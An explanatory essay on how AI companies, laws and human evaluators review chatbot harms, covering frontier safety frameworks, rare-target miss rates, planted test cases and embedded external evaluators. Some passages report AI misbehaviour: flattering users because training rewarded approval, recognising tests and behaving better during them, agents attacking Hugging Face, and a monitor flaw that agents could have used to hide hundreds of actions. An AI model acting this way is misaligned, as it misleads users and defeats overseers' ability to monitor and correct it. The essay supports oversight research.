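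Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 52%. Among other gaps, nearly all the companies lacked a systematic way to look for unknown risks.

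These scores measure companies' written frameworks, and a company may search harder or less hard for new risks than its framework requires. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. But this gap has practical consequences, since a thorough assessment of four listed threats did not cover the contractor platforms, an unlisted place where one of those threats could arise.

### What the law adds

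California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and review it at least once a year. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving certain dangers, such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. Developers regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

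New York's RAISE Act follows the same general approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

A company can write a separate document to meet such laws, as Anthropic does where their requirements differ from its own policy. Nathan Calvin calls Anthropic's document, the "frontier compliance framework", a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on internal use. Zvi reproduces this criticism in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Readers therefore need to check both the framework and the policy to know what Anthropic has to do.

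The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of harm, but its most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as ones that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, and Article 73 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The EU's 2026 Omnibus law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. Most general chatbots and companion apps are outside the high-risk categories.

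Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties, which they can meet by following the EU's Code of Practice. Developers who sign its safety chapter reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months. They also update the safety report for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and earlier if they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold. They must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

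Two widely used standards cover AI risks of every kind but let organisations decide how often to review them. The voluntary NIST AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations plan periodic reviews, decide how often to hold them and track unanticipated risks. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires risk assessments and management reviews "at planned intervals". A company could review emotional reliance yearly or weekly and meet either standard.

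Other laws deal with chatbots directly. California's SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and, at least every three hours, to remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027 the companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That figure is easy to collect, but a rise could mean that more users are in distress, that the chatbot has become better at recognising distress, or that more people are using it.

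China's rules on human-like interaction services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, are the closest legal counterpart to the work of chatbot evaluators. The draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required companies to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, intervene if they found signs of addiction, and have a person take over when a user explicitly mentioned suicide. It would also have required a formal safety assessment after events such as a major technical change or reaching a million registered users.

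The table puts the main regimes side by side. The row for China follows the draft.

| Regime | Who reviews which risks | Regular schedule | What triggers more | Who sees the result | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Anthropic: weapons, misalignment, automated research | Every 3–6 months | A much more capable public model or a much riskier internal one | The public, with redactions; at least 200 staff in full | Internal investigation and correction |
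| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | OpenAI: weapons, cyberattacks, self-improvement | Before major releases | A jump in capability or a change in use | Company leaders and a board committee; the public in part | Leaders can delay or restrict a model |
| SB 53, California | Large developers: catastrophic risk | Framework yearly; internal use about every 3 months | New models; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state; the public in part | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
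| RAISE Act, New York, from 2027 | Large developers: catastrophic risk | Framework yearly | Incidents within 72 hours | The state; the public in part | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers who sign: four named risks and any others they identify | Framework yearly; top models every 6 months | Doubts about the safety report; serious incidents within 2–15 days | The EU's AI Office | Fines under the AI Act |
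| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Developers: health, safety, fundamental rights | Continuous monitoring | Serious incidents within 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the most widespread | National authorities | Correction, withdrawal or fines |
| NIST framework | Any organisation: all AI risks | The organisation decides | The organisation decides | The organisation | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation: all AI risks | "Planned intervals" | Significant changes | Managers and certifiers | Possible loss of certificate |
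| SB 243, California | Companion chatbot companies: suicide and self-harm | Yearly report from July 2027 | None | The state's suicide prevention office | Users can sue |
| China's rules, December 2025 draft | Providers: dependence, addiction, self-harm and others | Ongoing assessment of users | Launch, major changes, a million users | Provincial regulators | Orders to correct or suspend the service |

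### Where everyday harm falls

The rules with the most elaborate reviews mostly concern catastrophes. Anthropic acknowledges this and assigns other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. The August report covered only three threats, all catastrophic. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to the report, mentions false information and job losses as examples of what the report leaves out.

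Neither alternative works like a Risk Report. A usage policy restricts what customers may do with a model. If Claude flatters someone into leaving a good job, the customer hasn't broken any rule, so nobody enforcing the policy would have a reason to look at the conversation. The policy also rarely changes. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* describes the revision that took effect on 12 November 2026 as the first in more than a year, whereas Anthropic published five versions of its scaling policy between February and July. This suggests that the company is working more actively on the scaling policy, though it doesn't prove that the policy's subject gets more careful thought.

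Anthropic's societal research is much closer to what evaluators of everyday harm need. Its study of disempowerment, for example, measured severe reality distortion in conversations with Claude. If that measurement were part of a Risk Report, Anthropic would have to revisit it within six months, explain any change and record what it decided. The scaling policy doesn't require this for societal research, so Anthropic can choose when, or whether, to repeat the measurement.

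The pattern has some exceptions. The EU's high-risk rules cover ordinary harms in hiring and medicine in detail, so the gap mainly concerns chatbots. The Code of Practice and Google DeepMind's framework include manipulation, although both focus on large-scale harm. China's draft addressed emotional dependence directly and set more specific triggers than most of the catastrophic-risk rules. Someone worried about a relative's attachment to a chatbot would find more to rely on in that draft than in any of the American company frameworks.

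#### Reasons to keep the two apart

The best argument for reviewing catastrophic risks separately is that some catastrophes can't be corrected afterwards. If a chatbot is slightly too flattering, its developer can notice the problem in a month of labels and retrain it. But developers can't wait for an engineered pandemic to learn how to prevent one. Reviewers of catastrophic risk therefore have to work from tests, security measures and arguments about what might happen, and they need to finish before the harm occurs.

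Different assessments also require different experts. A specialist in biological weapons has no particular skill at judging whether a chatbot encouraged a lonely man to avoid his brother, and a clinical psychologist can't assess whether someone could steal a model. If one committee had to approve both assessments, either could delay the other.

Anthropic says it wants the policy to focus on its central measures against the catastrophes it prioritises, rather than cover every obligation the company has. Its early experience with three-monthly evaluations supports this reasoning to some extent, since a larger scope would have meant even more tests in the same time. The August report is already too long for most readers to finish, with more than 60 pages on misalignment alone.

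#### Reasons to bring them closer

Thresholds based on single incidents leave out harm that reaches people one at a time. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in a year, each after months of private conversation, the deaths would exceed the 50 in California's definition of catastrophic risk. But they wouldn't have happened in one incident, so SB 53's yearly review wouldn't have to consider them as a catastrophic risk. OpenAI's weekly estimate of emotional attachment would be irrelevant to that review for the same reason.

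New legislation could make this difference larger. According to *Риск за $1 млрд. и животът на 50 души*, a Bulgarian account of a Politico story, Anthropic drafted a federal bill under which registered outside evaluators would periodically assess developers and their most advanced models. The evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report any imminent risk. The government could take strict measures only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model outside its developer's control posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosing risks, outside assessment and reporting critical incidents, which is a sensitive point for states such as California, Illinois and New York that have passed their own rules. In November, *We Must Pace the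 Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for federal law, including risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of AI progress.

The two kinds of risk can also have a common cause. OpenAI's April 2025 update made ChatGPT more flattering, and the company believes this happened partly because training rewarded what users liked. A model trained to please whoever is judging it might also give safety testers the answers they hope for. Evaluators who read everyday conversations could notice such a habit early. When the two kinds of risk are covered in separate reports on separate schedules, someone has to make sure the evaluators' findings reach the people who write the catastrophic-risk assessment.

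There is a strong case for separate teams of specialists, but that is no reason for only one team to have a deadline. Anthropic could keep everyday harms out of its scaling policy and still publish a short report on them every six months, with a named person responsible, a comparison with the previous figures and a list of decisions. The triggers could be as simple as a new memory feature, a change in the chatbot's personality or a doubling of severe cases in the weekly sample. The company already has the measurements for a first report, and it has shown with the contractor platforms that it is willing to publish corrections to earlier reports.

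## Why human evaluators miss problems and what helps

A deadline for reporting everyday harm helps only if evaluators notice the harm in what they review. Experiments with radiologists, baggage screeners and students suggest that people sometimes miss what they are looking for, particularly when it is rare. The sampling figures for the invented chatbot service don't account for such misses.

### Drifting attention and rare targets

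Psychologists have studied declining attention since the 1940s. In Norman Mackworth's best-known experiment, volunteers watched a clock hand for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more of these after the first half hour. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, the signals in such experiments vanish quickly, whereas a medical screening image stays in view until the expert moves on. A conversation also stays on the screen, so evaluators whose attention lapses can reread a passage if they notice the lapse.

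Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and measured how often their minds wandered. They conclude that mind wandering is the main reason people miss rare targets.

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) had made the problem with rare targets well known. Participants looked for a tool among overlapping pictures of objects, a rough imitation of baggage screening, and missed a far larger share of the tools when few images contained one.

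Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether this happens to experts at work. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported recognising a test case. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one session, knowing it was a study.

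A third set of results comes from a baggage-search game in which players had to look for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The table's figures for Wolfe's experiment come from *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

| Task | Missed when rare | Missed when more common |
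|---|---|---|
| Tools among pictures | 30% (target in 1% of displays) | 7% (in 50%) |
| Cancers in mammograms | 30% (in about 1% of cases) | 12% (in 50%) |
| Illegal items in a game | 73% (each under 0.15%) | 8% (each over 1%) |

The mammogram study is the most useful of these because the radiologists believed they were reading real patients' scans. But it is small. They missed 15 of the 50 cancers, so the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 19% to 44%. The two readings also differed in setting as well as in how rare cancers were, since one took place in a clinic and the other in a laboratory. Still, each of the 15 missed cancers was found by at least one of the six radiologists in the later session, and seven were found by all six, so most of the missed cancers were visible enough to find.

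Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People could still tell targets from other things about as well, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one. This shift was large, about 1.8 standard deviations. The true figure is probably smaller, because small studies reported the biggest effects, which can be a sign that weaker results went unpublished. The analysis found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

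For chatbots, this would mean that an evaluator who has read 400 harmless conversations in a row notices the flattering last line of the next one but decides it isn't a problem. A break can restore attention but probably won't change what the evaluator expects to find.

### From pictures to conversations

These numbers may not apply to evaluators of AI systems. In a typical laboratory search, people take about three seconds to decide that a letter isn't there, while an evaluator may spend three minutes weighing a chatbot's tone. Evaluators may also disagree about whether the tone is a problem, whereas everyone agrees on what a letter T is.

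An email experiment by Sawyer and Hancock is closer to evaluators' work. According to Kaspersky, a security company, they gave 33 students emails of which 1%, 5% or 20% carried malware, and the students found attacks harder to spot when they were rarer. The sample is small, and malware in an attachment is much easier to define than flattery. The direction of the effect probably carries over to reading, but the experiment doesn't establish that evaluators miss exactly 30%.

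In many laboratory studies, people learn after every trial whether they were right, but evaluators seldom do. Caruso and colleagues found that such feedback makes the shift considerably larger. Without feedback, people who sort items into categories can even shift the other way. In an experiment by Levari and colleagues, people began to include more doubtful items in a category as its real members became rarer.

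This could mislead a monthly review. If an update halves sycophancy, evaluators who no longer see blatant flattery may start marking mild compliments as sycophantic, which would hide part of the improvement. The team can check for this by putting some old borderline conversations back in the queue every month. If evaluators now call more of them sycophantic, their standard has changed.

Harmful conversations are rarest in the random sample of unflagged conversations. On the invented service, about 1 in 50,000 of these is harmful, so a team that reads 3,000 a week would encounter one about every 17 weeks. By then its members may have stopped expecting any, even though the sample is meant to reveal what the filter misses. If evaluators overlook 30% of the harm they read, finding none in 3,000 conversations is only as much evidence as finding none in 2,100 with no oversights, and the upper bound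 on the rate of harmful conversations rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 700.

### Deferring to the machine and running out of time

Evaluators may also accept a machine's output too readily, a tendency called automation bias. Much of the field evidence comes from policing and the courts. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reports that London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a match that was clearly wrong.

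People who can overrule an algorithm may also do so badly. US judges frequently reject an algorithm's advice to release a defendant before trial, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Human overseers can therefore add discrimination as well as fail to remove it. There are exceptions. Green himself mentions a child welfare agency in Allegheny County where staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

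Showing chatbot evaluators an automated grader's labels is most dangerous when they are checking that grader. Suppose a calibration set contains 100 harmful conversations, of which the grader flagged 80. Evaluators who can't see its labels recognise those 80 and 16 of the other 20, so they estimate its sensitivity at 83% (80 / 96). Evaluators who see the other 20 labelled "harmless" might recognise only 8 of them. Their estimate would be 91% (80 / 88), higher only because the grader's labels had swayed them.

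Telling evaluators to ignore the label is unlikely to be enough. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted despite training and instructions to verify the machine's output. Explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice. The team should therefore hide the label until the evaluator has recorded a judgement.

Evaluators also must not know which queue a conversation came from, because a queue of flagged conversations reveals the grader's verdict. Mixing 1,000 flagged and 3,000 unflagged conversations hides the queue and so counters automation bias, but it makes the rarity problem worse, because harmful conversations then make up about 1 in 500 of what evaluators read instead of 1 in 125.

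Overload adds to both. *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) quotes Green's remark that overseers often have many cases and "a tight schedule". At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, an evaluator can read about 720 words in three minutes. A conversation with 200 replies of 100 words each would take 83 minutes, even without the user's messages. An evaluator with a daily target has to skim it, although emotional reliance may be easiest to see in long conversations. Time limits should therefore depend on the length of the conversation.

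### Can oversight make a bad system look safe?

Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may overrule the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human input. He argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies ask. His main objection is that the policies therefore give governments permission to use faulty systems without fixing them.

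His best example is a 2016 Wisconsin case. The state's Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, but allowed courts to consider the scores in sentencing as long as judges used their own discretion. Green points out that if a score may only support a sentence the judge would have given anyway, there is no reason to use it. If it changes sentences, its errors matter, and there is little evidence that judges can correct them.

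Oversight can also shift blame. After the Detroit arrest, the companies behind the facial recognition system and the city's police chief all blamed the investigators. The investigators had been careless, but other people had chosen to buy and use a system whose technology was known to be less accurate on Black faces.

Green proposes "institutional oversight," which would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to obtain public approval.

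Gaube and colleagues accept his warning about an illusion of control, but their framework implies that oversight can work if an organisation designs it deliberately. Overseers need to receive the relevant information in time, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need training, authority and a workable way to intervene. Productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of a machine's output undermine these conditions, and reliance on AI can erode the expertise overseers need.

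Green doubts that organisations can meet these conditions in practice, and there is little evidence to settle the matter. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual argument or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

His evidence applies only partly to chatbot evaluators, because he studied people deciding whether to follow an algorithm in a particular case. Evaluators mostly read conversations afterwards, and their findings feed into reviews, which is closer to the institutional oversight he favours. But his point about false comfort applies fully, because a company can announce that trained people review conversations without saying how many they read, how much they miss or whether anyone has to act on what they find.

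*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers two tests of whether an overseer has real authority over a system. The system should respond to the overseer's reasons, and its behaviour should be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. A manager who is officially responsible for a chatbot but can't change it fails the second test. Overseers also need to be able to override a system without harming their careers, even if doing so means they handle fewer cases.

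It would help to give evaluators a direct way to stop a release. OpenAI went ahead with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o although some testers had said it felt slightly off. A developer could let any two evaluators pause a release for 48 hours while someone senior reads the conversations that worried them. The support for this idea comes more from past incidents and reasoning about incentives than from experiments. Because people sometimes use override powers badly, a short pause that ends automatically is safer than an unlimited veto.

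### Measuring misses with planted cases

A developer can produce the evidence Green asks for by planting conversations with known answers in the evaluators' queue. Airports test screeners in a similar way with software called Threat Image Projection, which adds fake guns or explosives to X-ray images of real bags, notifies screeners when they have found one, and tracks their performance.

Suppose a team plants 60 harmful conversations over 12 weeks and evaluators miss 12 of them. The estimated miss rate *p* is 12 / 60, or 20%. One standard way to calculate the 95% interval, the Wilson method, is

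(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *n* = 60 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from about 12% to 32%. To narrow it to 5 percentage points either side, the team would need about 250 planted cases.

A monitoring team can use the miss rate to correct its weekly count of harmful conversations. If evaluators confirm 8 harmful conversations in a sample of 1,000 flagged ones but miss 20% of those that are harmful, the sample probably contained 10 (8 / 0.8). The estimate for all flagged traffic then rises from 800 to 1,000 a week, with a range of roughly 900 to 1,200 from uncertainty in the miss rate alone.

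These figures describe the team and are too imprecise to rank its members. An evaluator who missed 2 of 10 planted cases could have a true miss rate from 6% to 51%. Evaluators should know that some cases are planted, but not which ones. The radiologists in the mammogram study knew there would be planted cases when they agreed to take part.

The accuracy of the estimated miss rate depends on which cases the team plants. If the team plants only blatant cases, evaluators will find nearly all of them and the estimate will be too low. The set should include subtle replies, long conversations and examples that the filter failed to flag. Planted cases can't measure how often evaluators miss a kind of harm that nobody has thought of.

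#### Do planted cases also reduce misses?

Planting known problems among the cases evaluators review can help them find more of the real ones, but perhaps not at the rate a monitoring team would use. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls in 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a T. One condition scattered 50 extra displays among these, all with a T, and showed people where it was after they answered. Another added a block of 50 extra displays halfway through, half of them with a T. Both changes helped people find more of the ordinary targets, with almost no extra false alarms. People also searched for about a quarter of a second longer before concluding that there was no T.

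Further experiments showed that the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets matched the real ones. When people searched for both T and O, planting more of one letter mainly helped them find that letter. The researchers attribute the benefit to a change in how often people expected targets to appear, since feedback alone didn't explain it.

The scattered cases raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. The team would have to plant about 320 harmful conversations to reach 25% in a weekly queue of 1,000 flagged conversations, 8 of them harmful. That would add 16 hours of reading a week. Planting five a week will let the team measure how often evaluators miss harmful conversations, but it probably won't prevent many misses.

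In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each scan.

### Second readers, specialist queues and breaks

Some harmful conversations are hard for everyone, so adding a second reader helps less than it would if readers' misses were independent. Suppose two readers each miss 20% of harmful conversations. If their misses are independent, both will miss 4%. If every reader misses the same 10% and the other misses are random, both will miss about 11%. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on double reading as mixed, with one study finding that it reduced the rarity effect and another finding that it didn't.

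Whether to use a second reader depends on the purpose of the review. If the first evaluator found 8 of the 10 harmful conversations in a sample of 1,000, a second person who spends 50 hours rereading the sample can find at most 2 more. In the same time, that person could read 1,000 new flagged conversations and find about 8. Reading new conversations is therefore a better use of time for learning what a chatbot does wrong. A second reader makes more sense when a decision affects one person, such as whether to alert a suicidal user's relative. Second readers also reveal disagreements between evaluators.

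Evaluators with a specialist queue see a particular harm more often. The baggage game suggests this matters, because players seemed to adjust to how often each item appeared. An evaluator checking for twenty harms may see harmful conversations fairly often and still overlook the one kind that comes up twice a year. Someone who reads only conversations with suspected delusions will recognise an unusual one sooner but may pay less attention to other harms, so specialists should spend part of the week on the general sample.

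A team can use planted cases to check whether evaluators' attention drifts enough to justify shorter shifts or more breaks. If evaluators missed 3 of 30 planted cases in the morning and 9 of 30 in the afternoon, more breaks would be worth trying, although the difference could be chance.

Some obvious remedies have worked poorly in the laboratory. Becker and colleagues list several that failed, including eye trackers that showed people which parts of a display they hadn't looked at and a forced delay before they could answer. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that of seven changes Wolfe's group tried in a later study, only bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback improved detection, and false alarms rose as well. Making evaluators wait 30 seconds before they can click "harmless" probably wouldn't help much.

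### The cost to evaluators

Many of these remedies make people read more disturbing material. The planted conversations would add 320 descriptions of self-harm, delusion or abuse each week, and a specialist in self-harm might read little else.

Reviewing disturbing material can harm the people who do it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US content moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. Much of what they saw was pictures and video, but text can be harmful too. Kenyan workers who had labelled passages about violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI told Time magazine in 2023 that the work had left them mentally scarred.

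A developer can limit how many hours a week anyone spends on the worst queues, let evaluators skip a conversation without giving a reason, and pay for confidential counselling outside the management chain. Contractors need the same protection as employees, and skipped conversations shouldn't count against a daily target. These precautions are sensible, though the evidence for them is much weaker than the evidence on rare targets.

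Content warnings can conflict with hiding the grader's label. The evaluator can be warned that a conversation mentions suicide without learning whether the grader thought the chatbot had replied badly. A model could also summarise graphic parts of the user's messages, as long as the evaluator still sees the chatbot's exact words.

Evaluators are also likely to find the work harder when they can't act on what they read, for example when a contractor sees a suicide plan in a conversation with no account attached. The developer could give each conversation a reference number that only its emergency team can trace to an account, so the contractor can report the case to that team without learning who the person is.

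## Evaluators from outside the company

A developer can measure how many harmful conversations its evaluators miss, but it also decides whether anyone else learns the result. An outside evaluator can check such figures and tell the public if it finds them wrong, much as METR publicly criticised part of Anthropic's February Risk Report.

Outsiders may also find things that insiders overlook. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside evaluators bring independent methods, specialised expertise and fresh perspectives. It adds that they complement rather than replace a company's own safety teams, who know the company's systems better.

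In a pilot in the summer of 2026, the safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to examine the software that monitors the company's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has fixed all the ones that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this.

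An outsider's favourable verdict is also more convincing than the company's own, provided that the outsider was free to publish an unfavourable one.

### Why one test of a finished model is not enough

Outside evaluators often have to test a model quickly, just before its release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then got only four days. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

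More days of testing would help, but a model could still recognise the test and behave better during it. Apollo Research (2026), which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues that evaluators therefore need deeper access.

Testing a finished model also shows little about how it came to behave as it does. Apollo Research wants outsiders to assess the training run as well, including the rewards, the training data, copies of the model saved during training and the developer's response to warning signs. For example, a tester who chatted with GPT-4o after OpenAI's April 2025 update could have noticed the flattery, but only someone with the training records could have seen that OpenAI had added a reward for thumbs-ups.

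The test also ends too early to catch harms between a person and a chatbot. Someone who approved GPT-4o in March 2025 would have known nothing about the April version, and a four-day test cannot capture a user becoming attached over two months.

### Three forms of access

An embedded evaluator is an outsider with ongoing access to a developer's systems and records, similar to an employee's. The table compares this access with two more limited forms.

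| Form | What the evaluator sees | What the evaluator can easily miss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off test | Replies to the evaluator's own prompts | Training, later updates, real conversations | SecureBio's four days with Astra |
| Review of a written report | The company's arguments and some unpublished evidence | Whatever the company left out or didn't know | METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports |
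| Embedded evaluation | Internal code, records and staff | Whatever the company withholds | METR and Redwood's three weeks at OpenAI |

A reviewer could have checked every argument in Anthropic's February Risk Report and still missed the contractor platforms that ran without biological weapons filters. An embedded evaluator could have requested a list of everywhere the filters were off, but only if they had thought to ask for it.

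Even embedded evaluators need time to use their access. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers then investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they spent only six days on site and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the output of the agents they used was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

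### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day, committing to "employee-like access" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Anthropic soon named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first partner. According to CNBC (2026), Faculty's staff will test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether Anthropic's models behave in line with human values.

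Neither pledge settled what makes such an evaluation credible. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, proposes five conditions:

- Independence. AI companies don't own or govern the evaluator, have no other significant business with it, and never make payment depend on its findings.
- Variety. Several organisations with different expertise cover different risks, and can say where they disagree.
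- Transparency. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- Protection from retaliation. An evaluator with unflattering findings doesn't have to fear a lawsuit or the loss of its funding.
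- Access. Evaluators can use the same systems, data and offices as senior employees who assess comparable risks, and can talk to staff one to one. The exception is sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

Apollo Research holds its staff to its own principles. It excludes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating that organisation, refuses work that would misrepresent its results, and shares sensitive information with as few people as is practical. The last principle should reassure companies, which, according to CNA, worry that evaluators could take their secrets to rivals.

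On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord. They agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but CNBC reports that questions of funding, access and reporting remained open.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

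Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave for firing him was how he had communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was his job. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company gave this reason verbally and without details. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni recalls being told in his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing.

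OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company's research leaders say an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. They also refer to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. They deny that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and say OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

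The statement doesn't say what the breach was, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, the dismissals could make evaluation harder. Balesni said publicly that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. He is a party to the dispute, but employees who don't know what the three did wrong have a reason to be careful around evaluators. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

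### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors.

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
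| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

These pilots are a real expansion. Apollo is sending six people for four months, or about 100 person-weeks, compared with six person-weeks for METR and Redwood's summer pilot. But the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Von Arx points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Zvi, who welcomes the pilots in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, objects that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

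OpenAI answers that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

### Testing a safety claim

In Apollo's pilot, the developer makes specific claims about its models, and the evaluator looks for evidence for and against them, then publishes its conclusions and their limits. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) had already argued in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their safety tests, such as having considered every serious threat. They thought developers could not yet justify many of these assumptions well.

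The four claims in the pilot concern "subversion", which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as a model undermining the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors. Apollo will report first on training, then on tests, internal use and detection.

The same design could work for everyday harm. Suppose a developer claims that, since its spring update, its chatbot rarely encourages emotional reliance. The second and third columns below adapt Apollo's four claims to this invented example.

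| Claim about subversion | Claim about emotional reliance | Data the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise it | Training did not reward replies that deepen reliance | Reward signals, user ratings, high-scoring replies, copies of the model from different stages of training |
| Strong tests do not elicit it | Long, realistic conversations with lonely users do not produce such replies | The model with the memory and system prompt that users get, plus the company's own test results |
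| Models have not attempted it in internal use | At most 1 in 10,000 live conversations contains such a reply | Random samples of flagged and unflagged conversations, some users' histories over months, complaints, dates of updates |
| The reasoning behind it would be detectable | The company's monitoring would notice such replies | The rubric, the grader's labels, evaluators' notes, miss rates on planted cases |

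The evaluator has to draw the random samples, because the company could otherwise choose harmless conversations. By the rule of three, 30,000 conversations with no bad replies would support the claimed limit of 1 in 10,000. Reading them would take six people more than a third of their working time over four months.

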